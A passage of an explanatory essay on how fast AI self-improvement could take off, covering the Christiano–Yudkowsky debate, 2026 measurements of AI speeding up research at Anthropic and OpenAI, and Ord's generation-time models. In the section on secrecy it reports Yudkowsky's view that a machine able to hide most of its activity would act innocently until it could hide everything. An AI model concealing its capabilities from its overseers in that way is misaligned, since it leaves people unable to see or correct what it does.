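If the first powerful self-improver came after machines that were very capable but not self-improving, its arrival could be more abrupt. Once a machine that was already excellent at other tasks began to work on AI, it would find the improvements that nobody had used it to look for.

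Christiano replied that improving AI is one kind of work among many. He expected AI to get good at it at about the same time as other work, and people to use AI for AI research as soon as it helped. So far, events have fit his view better, since programming was one of the first skilled jobs that language models learned. The Darwin Gödel Machine also improves itself without understanding its own neural network.

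### What an abrupt arrival would take

Four conditions would make it likely that the first powerful self-improving machine appears with little warning.

- There is a sharp threshold. One advance takes *k* from well below 1 to well above it, so precursors have done little to speed up research. The evidence that such a threshold exists is still weak.
- There is an overhang. Otherwise a machine that crosses the threshold soon has to wait for new chips or slow experiments.
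- Few people have tried before. A crowded field will usually have found the mediocre versions already.
- The project is secret. If it sells or publishes its precursors, rivals can copy them and everyone else can see what is coming.

Even without secrecy, the machine's own growth could be abrupt, but the rest of the world would have more warning. Earlier work on a problem doesn't fully protect against surprise either. According to Yudkowsky, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 shocked researchers who had worked on protein structure for years, even though the first AlphaFold had already surprised them.

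Investors put $650 million into Jeff Clune's company, so the condition about earlier effort clearly fails in 2026. Secrecy is partial, because AI companies sell their models but can use a new one internally before anyone outside has seen it. Yudkowsky expects the most advanced AI to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale. He also thinks a machine that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything. In that case, people might see the precursors without learning what they could do.

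### How often does technology jump?

Past inventions give some idea of how unusual an abrupt arrival would be. The research group AI Impacts looked for cases where a technology suddenly leapt ahead of its earlier trend. It measured each leap by the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. If a speed record had been rising by 2 km/h a year and then rose by 60 km/h at once, the leap would be thirty years.

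AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends from 21 case studies. It calls a leap of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It calls a leap robust if the researchers judged that it clearly broke with the past trend.

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Leaps of at least 10 years | 88 |
| Leaps of at least 100 years | 39 |
| Separate events that produced the 88 leaps | 63 |
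| Trends with a leap of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a leap of at least 100 years | 15 |
| Events that produced a large and robust leap | 10 |

Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that each of those ten events clearly contributed more progress than another century of the old trend would have. Technology can therefore advance in sudden jumps, so Christiano can't treat smooth progress as a law.

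But the study doesn't show how often technological progress jumps, because AI Impacts mostly looked at technologies that someone had suggested as seemingly discontinuous, then dropped the unpromising ones. *A prior for technological discontinuities* is an attempt to correct for this by starting from 50 technologies. Twelve seemed to have had a big discontinuity. If a third of those held up under a more thorough check, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%, and the author suspects that even this is too high.

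Measuring leaps in years also makes the results hard to apply to AI. If a technology improves by 0.1% a year, a gain of 11% is a leap of more than a century. If it doubles every year, a hundredfold gain is a leap of less than seven years, which is too small for AI Impacts to count. AI has been improving quickly, so it could change the world abruptly without a leap that AI Impacts would have recorded.

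### The 2020s so far

World output hasn't doubled in four years and still grows by only a few percent a year. This is consistent with both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts. Christiano predicted the order of events, not their dates, and Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend until a powerful AI suddenly ended the trend and probably killed everyone.

The order in which AI systems have appeared is more informative. In 2021 Yudkowsky guessed that the gap between mediocre and great self-improving AI would be about a month, or possibly an hour. The Darwin Gödel Machine dates from 2025, and by May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code. If these systems count as mediocre, the gap is already more than a year, and Christiano was right that mediocre self-improvers would come first and that people would use them.

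Yudkowsky could say that neither case counts. People still do essential parts of the work in both, so the mediocre self-improver he had in mind may not have arrived. He also predicted that after any fast takeoff, people would be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. That may be true, but it makes his view hard to test in advance, because no number of precursors would count against it.

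Both 2008 positions have fared worse. Hanson expected the great speed-up to come from brain emulations, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Yudkowsky's best guess was a small, well-understood program, but today's leading systems are huge networks that nobody fully understands. Soares and Bensinger concede that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go. Yudkowsky sees some support for his view in DeepMind's Go programs, which went from below the best human players to far above them within a few years, without rewriting themselves. Their progress supports his claim that AI can surpass people quickly, but it isn't evidence that self-improvement will be the cause.

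*Lossy self-improvement* describes an oligopoly of two or perhaps three laboratories with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. That is far fewer projects than Hanson's picture suggests, but no single project has pulled away from the rest. The essay argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff.

In his 2022 reply to Soares and Bensinger, Christiano predicted that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other kinds of work. His median guess was about $1 trillion. The prediction would be wrong if research doubled in pace while AI was worth far less than that elsewhere. Self-improvement would then have run ahead of the rest of the economy, as Yudkowsky expected.

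## Who is driving AI progress in 2026, people or machines?

By late 2026, at least one company may have been close to the doubling in Christiano's prediction. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR concluded Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one, and that most of the speed-up came from AI.

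AI can cause most of a speed-up in AI progress without causing most of the progress, because AI was already improving quickly before the speed-up began. Crossover has passed only if machines account for more than half of total progress.

### The laboratories' own measures

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its merged code written by Claude, which rose from a few percent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic considers this count conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code generated by other software. But the figure only counts lines, so if an engineer spends a morning working out why a training run keeps crashing and then asks Claude for a forty-line fix, all forty lines count as Claude's.

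Engineers were also merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic also measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes this as work that AI completes while people supervise only its general direction. The share rose from about 1% early in the year to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged in a September post that its own models had rated the work, so the figure depends on how well Claude can judge who led it.

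In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a model.

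That definition doesn't specify how often the intern has to succeed. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%, so the agents still failed or needed a person about two times in three.

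The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

OpenAI also warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The success rate rises even if the agents are no better when researchers stop handing over tasks they have learned the agents can't do, but it understates the agents' improvement if researchers give them harder tasks as they get better.

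### Why a share of the work isn't a share of growth

A research project might take 100 days, with 25 spent on coding and 75 on choosing the problem, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI did 80% of the coding instantly, the remaining coding would take 5 days, so the project would take 80 days and the laboratory would work 1.25 times as fast. If AI did all the coding instantly, the project would still take 75 days, and the laboratory would work only 1.33 times as fast.

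In general, if AI removes a fraction *p* of the time a project used to take:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

To double the pace, AI has to halve the total time, which it can't do in this example by coding alone. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. Human review became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code.

The example may understate the gain, because new projects become worthwhile when coding takes less work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of software error at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But this didn't advance Anthropic's research by four years, because nobody would have spent four years on it. Projects that a laboratory takes up only once they require little work are usually worth less than the ones it was already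 doing.

### How much faster are the models improving?

Measuring how fast the models improve avoids these difficulties. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version. If the scores of Anthropic's models rise twice as fast as before, the pace of improvement has doubled, whatever the reason.

Anthropic's own statements have been cautious. In August, it said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the statement was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though the company also considered a figure above 2 plausible. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI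 in 2027* reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model, gave a speed-up factor of at least 1.5.

METR's estimate is higher, partly because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
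|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

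Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in informal polls, where users of its best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. According to the same article, METR also doubted its own estimate because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

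METR is confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guesses that about 80% came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check this guess. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

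If the guess is right, AI accounts for an estimated 40% of Anthropic's current pace of progress. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI supplies 80% of the increase, or 0.8. Without that contribution, the pace would be 1.2.

Anthropic's and METR's statements therefore differ less than they seem to. Anthropic said that AI hadn't doubled its pace, and on METR's figures AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the earlier pace. But the 40% is very uncertain. If the new pace is 1.3 times the old one, AI supplies only 18% of it. If it is 3 times, AI supplies 53%, which would put Anthropic just past crossover. These percentages exclude any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

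Anthropic may not be typical. By OpenAI's version of the index, leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index, so even that difference may not be a real speed-up.

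### Whose ideas are they?

A pace of 1.2 without AI's contribution would still be rapid. To judge how much the machines depend on people, we also need to know what would happen if people stopped contributing.

OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one said Codex had found key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety still credited people with every idea they named.

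These are people's recollections of their own work, and it is easy to forget who first said something in a long conversation. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing an agent that works alone. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agent couldn't look up the answers, and asked it to write its own paper on each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when data in a table has changed too much for a model's predictions to be trusted.

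The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed its two papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments, repairing its computing environment and writing up the results with almost no help. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix.

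Its judgement was much worse. It began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. It had planned about 42 hours of exploration on the personas question but settled on an approach after five. On the other question, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap".

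The agent also had access to AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults the authors later found. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of trying a different approach. It finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures. But two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. More capable models have also come out since, so the test doesn't show a lasting limit on what AI can do.

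It is also unclear how much this sort of research matters for progress. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through a brilliant idea, and that people usually scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. In one Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week.

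In that experiment, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents tried to improve the score. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agent no score, so it had to decide what would count as an answer. Together, the two results suggest that AI could continue some lines of work alone for a while, but would need people to notice when one was no longer worth pursuing.

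AI models seem to be getting better at judging what a researcher should do next. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked various Claude models what they would have done instead. A judge model preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's actual step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

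AI progress depends more on people than on machines. By METR's figures, people would make progress at 60% of the current pace without the recent contribution from AI. Nobody has shown that AI would come close to that pace without people.

### Crediting people, computing power and AI labour

"People or machines" is also too simple a choice. A laboratory needs researchers, computing power for experiments, and AI labour, meaning the work of its agents. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how to divide up the credit:

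growth in research effort = sum of (share of spending × growth) over all inputs

An input's share of spending is a guide to how much it matters at the margin. If an extra dollar of computing power brought more progress than an extra dollar of salary, a sensible laboratory would move money from salaries to computing power until an extra dollar of either brought the same progress. The figures below are invented to show the method.

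| Input | Share of spending | Growth in a month | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 30% | 2% | 0.6 points |
| Computing power for experiments | 60% | 5% | 3.0 points |
| AI labour | 10% | 20% | 2.0 points |
| All inputs | 100% | | 5.6 points |

The method measures what makes research effort grow. AI labour accounts for only a tenth of the spending here but gets over a third of the credit, because it is growing fastest. Researchers get 11% of the credit, and would have got none if the laboratory had hired nobody that month, even if every idea had been theirs. The method is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if an input disappeared.

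It also needs figures that companies don't publish. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes on AI labour. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth is hard to interpret without the starting share, since a rise from 0.1% to 10% would matter but one from 0.01% to 1% hardly would. OpenAI has since reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices it charges customers. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000 a researcher, so AI labour may no longer be a minor expense.

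Models improve through both better research methods and bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. If a model benefits equally from either, bigger training runs account for a little under 60% of the combined growth. That share came from chips that people paid for and didn't require any research by AI.

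Combining this with METR's figures gives a very rough division of Anthropic's current progress. If the same split held at Anthropic before the speed-up, bigger training runs supplied nearly 0.6 of the old pace of 1, and better algorithms supplied just over 0.4. The new pace of 2 adds 0.8 from AI and 0.2 from other causes. AI would then supply about 40% of current progress, bigger training runs just under 30%, and human research and everything else just over 30%, so no single source would supply most of it.

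By this count, neither people nor machines are clearly contributing more to AI progress, and the first machine past crossover hasn't arrived, although it has if measured by lines of code. No company claims to have the third kind of "first", a machine that keeps improving with no human work, and Kirgis and colleagues' results give little reason to think that an unannounced one exists.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

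Even if AI contributed 40% of progress, keeping up the pace could still require ever more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if the number of people and chips stopped growing. They call this a "self-sustaining acceleration", and their calculation has four steps.

1. Raising a model's ECI score by one point takes roughly 15% more efficient algorithms.
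2. Algorithms have been tripling in efficiency each year while research inputs also roughly tripled. So 15% more efficient algorithms take about 15% more research effort.
3. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, that is about 9% a point.

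Since 9% is below 15%, they conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. In terms of Yudkowsky's reactor, *k* is about 0.6, enough to multiply what people achieve by about 2.5 in the end. The conclusion is therefore compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled. (Cunningham himself works at METR.)

The result is sensitive to each number. The fourfold gain comes from staff estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. At those gains, each point adds only 2% to 4%, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

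A higher estimate of algorithmic progress would instead lower the requirement. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold progress a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold a year that covers all stages of training. If research inputs still only tripled, the same effort would produce about twice as much progress, and the requirement would fall from 15% to about 7%. The loop would then already be self-sustaining, if the fourfold gain was real.

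The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Coding agents helped little at first and now help a lot, so their contribution was probably larger late in that period than early in it. Cunningham and colleagues expect the feedback loop to keep strengthening and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

If AI did start to accelerate its own progress, the acceleration might not last long. AI is better at improving some parts of training than others, and some parts have little room left for improvement. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its speed. Some better algorithms also work only in larger training runs, so they would bring little benefit if computing power stopped growing. Progress could be rapid in areas where results are easy to check, such as code and mathematics, while other abilities improve much more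 slowly.

Ramez Naam, who used the example of Intel to argue that feedback loops don't have to run away, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which is close to what Cunningham and colleagues calculated with the lower productivity figures. Naam added that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

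In November, Naam returned to the subject with newer data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that forecasts of an imminent explosion rely on benchmarks, which favour tasks with clear right and wrong answers. Inside OpenAI and Google, AI can reliably complete only much shorter tasks than those forecasts imply. He also finds that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts predicted. He uses little data from Anthropic because it hasn't released as much detail. METR studied only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they looked at.

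METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data. But it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and isn't confident in this conclusion, according to Infobae.

Some of the people building these systems take the possibility of an explosion seriously. In a September 2026 paper, Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and others argue that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. They signed it as individuals. According to InfoCom, they reason that AI systems can be copied and run side by side, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models.

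A thousandfold increase in researchers wouldn't make research a thousand times as fast, because the new researchers would share the same chips for their experiments. Hinton and his co-authors accept that limited hardware, the difficulty of automating the last parts of the work or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. They want governments to require companies to report how much of their research is automated, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending. The spending reports could supply the figure for AI labour that Cunningham and colleagues couldn't find.

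## How does the origin of the first machine affect the speed of takeoff?

Spending reports of that kind would help to show how much of the effort in AI research comes from machines. In Bostrom's account, effort is one of two quantities that decide how fast a takeoff runs. The other is the difficulty of further improvement. Thorstad states the relation as:

rate of intelligence change = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

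Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Doubling optimisation power or halving recalcitrance would double the speed of improvement.

### What crossover does to the effort

The effort depends mainly on how many researchers the project can hire until crossover, when the system starts doing most of the work itself. After that, the effort grows as the system improves.

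If the difficulty of improving a system stays the same, a fixed team of people adds the same amount of intelligence every year. A system whose effort to improve itself is proportional to its intelligence adds the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If the difficulty also falls as the system improves, that percentage rises. In one of Bostrom's models, which Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

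No real quantity can become infinite, so a curve like this must stop fitting at some point. Thorstad cites a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, in which the world's population would have become infinite by 2026 if this kind of growth had continued. Population grew extremely fast for much of the twentieth century, but then growth slowed, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

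Bostrom expects the effort to rise even before crossover, because a human-level system would attract money and researchers. He also expects some easy improvements to be available, such as giving the system a much larger library to learn from. Thorstad finds improvements like these plausible, but sees no reason to think they would be large enough, or continue for long enough, to produce a superintelligence.

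The size of this overhang depends on how the first machine arises, because precursors use up easy improvements. Bostrom imagines a human-level system that reads very fast and learns a great deal as soon as it gets internet access. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks why such a system wouldn't have already read most of the internet while it was still getting better at reading.

Language models have developed much as the commenter expected, learning from huge amounts of internet text long before they match people at everything. If a machine came suddenly from an obscure method, more of these improvements might still be available to it. An abrupt origin can therefore raise the effort and lower the difficulty of improving it at the same time.

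### A model with people and machines

A simple model shows how much the starting point matters. It adapts the equations in Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which in turn come from economists' models of how research produces growth:

dA/dt = δ(H + CA)^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising.
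- H is the amount of human research labour.
- C is the computing power that runs AI researchers, so CA is the amount of machine labour.
- δ, λ and β mean the same as in the earlier model of software research: the overall pace, crowding among researchers, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The model treats human and machine labour as interchangeable, and the examples below keep H and C fixed. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of growth:

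growth rate of A = δ(H + CA)^λ ÷ A^β

This resembles Bostrom's relation, with effort above the line and difficulty below it.

Suppose λ is 0.5, so that four times as much labour makes progress twice as fast. If machine labour grows gradually until it equals human labour, total labour is twice human labour, and progress is √2, or about 1.41, times as fast as people would manage alone with the same software. Machines then do half the work, but losing them would slow research by only about 29%, because the remaining people would get in each other's way less.

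Suppose instead that machine labour arrives all at once at 100 times H, perhaps because a company already has enough chips to run that many AI researchers. The total is then 101H, and progress is about 10 times as fast. With λ at 0.5, a million machines as able as John von Neumann would accomplish 1,000 times as much as one. Crowding could be worse than this. In one scenario that Yudkowsky outlines, an "intelligence fizzle", millions of such machines accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

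Once machines do nearly all the work, H hardly matters, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). This factor is about 1.15 if β is 0.3, so growth keeps speeding up, but about 0.81 if β is 0.8, so growth keeps slowing down.

The table compares the growth rate of A under the two starts, as a multiple of the rate people alone would have achieved at the outset.

| Start | β | At the outset | After A doubles | After A rises a hundredfold |
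|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual (CA = H) | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Gradual (CA = H) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Abrupt (CA = 100H) | 0.3 | 10 | 12 | 25 |
| Abrupt (CA = 100H) | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 2.5 |

In this model, the origin of the first machine sets the size of the starting jump, while λ and β determine whether growth keeps accelerating. An abrupt start with β at 0.8 begins about seven times as fast as a gradual start with β at 0.3. By the time A has risen a hundredfold, both are growing at the same rate, and after that the gradual one grows faster.

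The first row also shows that growth doesn't have to speed up at crossover. Better software increases machine labour but not human labour, so while people do much of the work, the extra effort may not keep up with the extra difficulty. Growth speeds up only when:

λ × machines' share of the labour > β

With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.3, growth speeds up only if machines do more than 60% of the work. If β is 0.8 instead, they would have to do more than 160%, so growth never speeds up.

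Suppose that people alone would initially double A at a rate of once a year. If β is 0.3, A becomes infinite in less than nine months after an abrupt start, and in nearly seven years after a gradual one. If β is 0.8, A never becomes infinite, but in the first year it still doubles more than five times after an abrupt start, compared with about once after a gradual one. A takeoff can therefore be very fast even if growth slows throughout.

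Ord points out that because A measures efficiency, such a model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He suggests treating the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do some of both. But more labour may not be enough to produce a machine that surpasses people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might not help much where there is no such check.

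### Generation time

The values in these examples become infinite partly because the equation unrealistically lets every tiny improvement in A contribute to the next one immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to finish writing a tool or training a model before it can use it, so improvement comes in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round its "generation time".

Physicists use the same term for chain reactions. In Fermi's first reactor, *k* reached 1.0006, so each round produced slightly more neutrons than the last. According to Yudkowsky, about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, when products of the original fissions broke down further. The reaction couldn't grow without these late neutrons, so their delay slowed it, and the number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same *k*, the number would have doubled every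 tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times as fast with the same gain per round.

Rounds also change what kind of growth is possible. Suppose A starts at 1 and rises at a rate of A² a year. If improvement is continuous, A becomes infinite after one year. If there is instead one round a year, which adds A² to A, then A is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million after the next four. A still grows very fast, but it is finite on every date.

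In mathematics, a curve has a singularity if it rises without limit as it approaches a particular date. Ord proves that when improvement comes in rounds, there is a singularity if and only if two conditions hold.

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord names this the Zeno condition.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to an infinite total.

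If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds can take place before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the second fails, A stays below some ceiling however many rounds there are. If both hold, A must pass every finite level by the time the sum of the generation times has elapsed.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If round *n* instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, the total is finite, at a little over 100 years. A then becomes infinite by the end of that time even if round *n* adds only 1/n to it. A singularity therefore depends much more on the rounds getting shorter than on their gains getting bigger.

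### Solomonoff's series

The best-known example of shrinking generation times is the speed explosion, in which machines design faster processors for themselves. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described it in 1985. Each doubling of speed halves the time until the next one, so if the first takes 2 years, the total is:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so both of Ord's conditions hold. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the machines don't have to double in speed with each generation. A singularity would still occur if the tenth generation were 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth 10,000 times as fast, but not if they were only 10 and 100 times as fast.

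But suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because a factory needs that long to make and install new chips.

| Doubling | Finished after, with no minimum | Finished after, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 3 years | 3 years |
| 3rd | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 5th | 3.875 years | 4 years |
| 6th | 3.94 years | 4.25 years |
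| 9th | 3.99 years | 5 years |

The singularity disappears. After four years, computers run at 32 times their starting speed instead of infinitely fast, and after that their speed doubles four times a year.

Any minimum length for a round, however short, prevents a singularity. But if the minimum were one second, computers would get tens of millions of times faster before it made any difference. We therefore can't use Ord's theorem to work out how fast a takeoff can be in practice, which depends on how short the rounds can get.

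The minimum time depends on the kind of improvement. Ord estimates that redesigning a harness could take seconds and improving pretraining takes months, while developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, since they affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. AI might shorten any of these times considerably, but he thinks they are very unlikely to shrink towards zero.

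He considers the following course of events quite plausible.

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. Machines do more and more of it, so the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. The possible improvements start to run out, and AI levels off.

The origin of the first powerful machine mainly affects the second phase, which could last for years if the machine has many precursors or be over in days if it arrives abruptly. The later phases depend more on how long it takes to train models and build chips, which could be much the same either way.

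The kind of machine that comes first also affects how the second phase begins. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own harness, completed 80 rounds in two weeks, or about one every four hours. A machine that can improve only by training a successor might need months for each round. If the first powerful machine improves by editing its harness, it could improve rapidly for a short time, then wait a long time for the next training run.

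### What could an observer measure?

A rising growth rate is not, by itself, a sign of a singularity. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would grow about 310-fold. But the pattern could continue forever without the measure ever becoming infinite.

Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can establish whether an explosion is under way unless we make strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Growth that has been speeding up could level off, and growth that has been slowing could speed up. Measurements still provide some evidence, and he recommends also tracking how quickly the generation time is falling and how much further it could fall. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

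A measure can also become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a system that fails once every ten hours improves until it never fails, that time becomes infinite, although the system is still doing the same tasks. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, is somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system was perfectly reliable at tasks like those in the test, but it might still be unable, for example, to learn on the job or have original ideas.

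### Estimates of a software explosion

Several economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate how fast takeoff would be if AI improved its own software without more chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that an explosion driven by software alone is plausible. They focused on the returns to software research, which in the model above means whether λ is greater than β.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one. This is much slower than a takeoff in days, but faster than most sceptics expect. Davidson and Houlden base the estimate on four main inputs.

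- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves when a laboratory first uses AI that can fully automate AI research.
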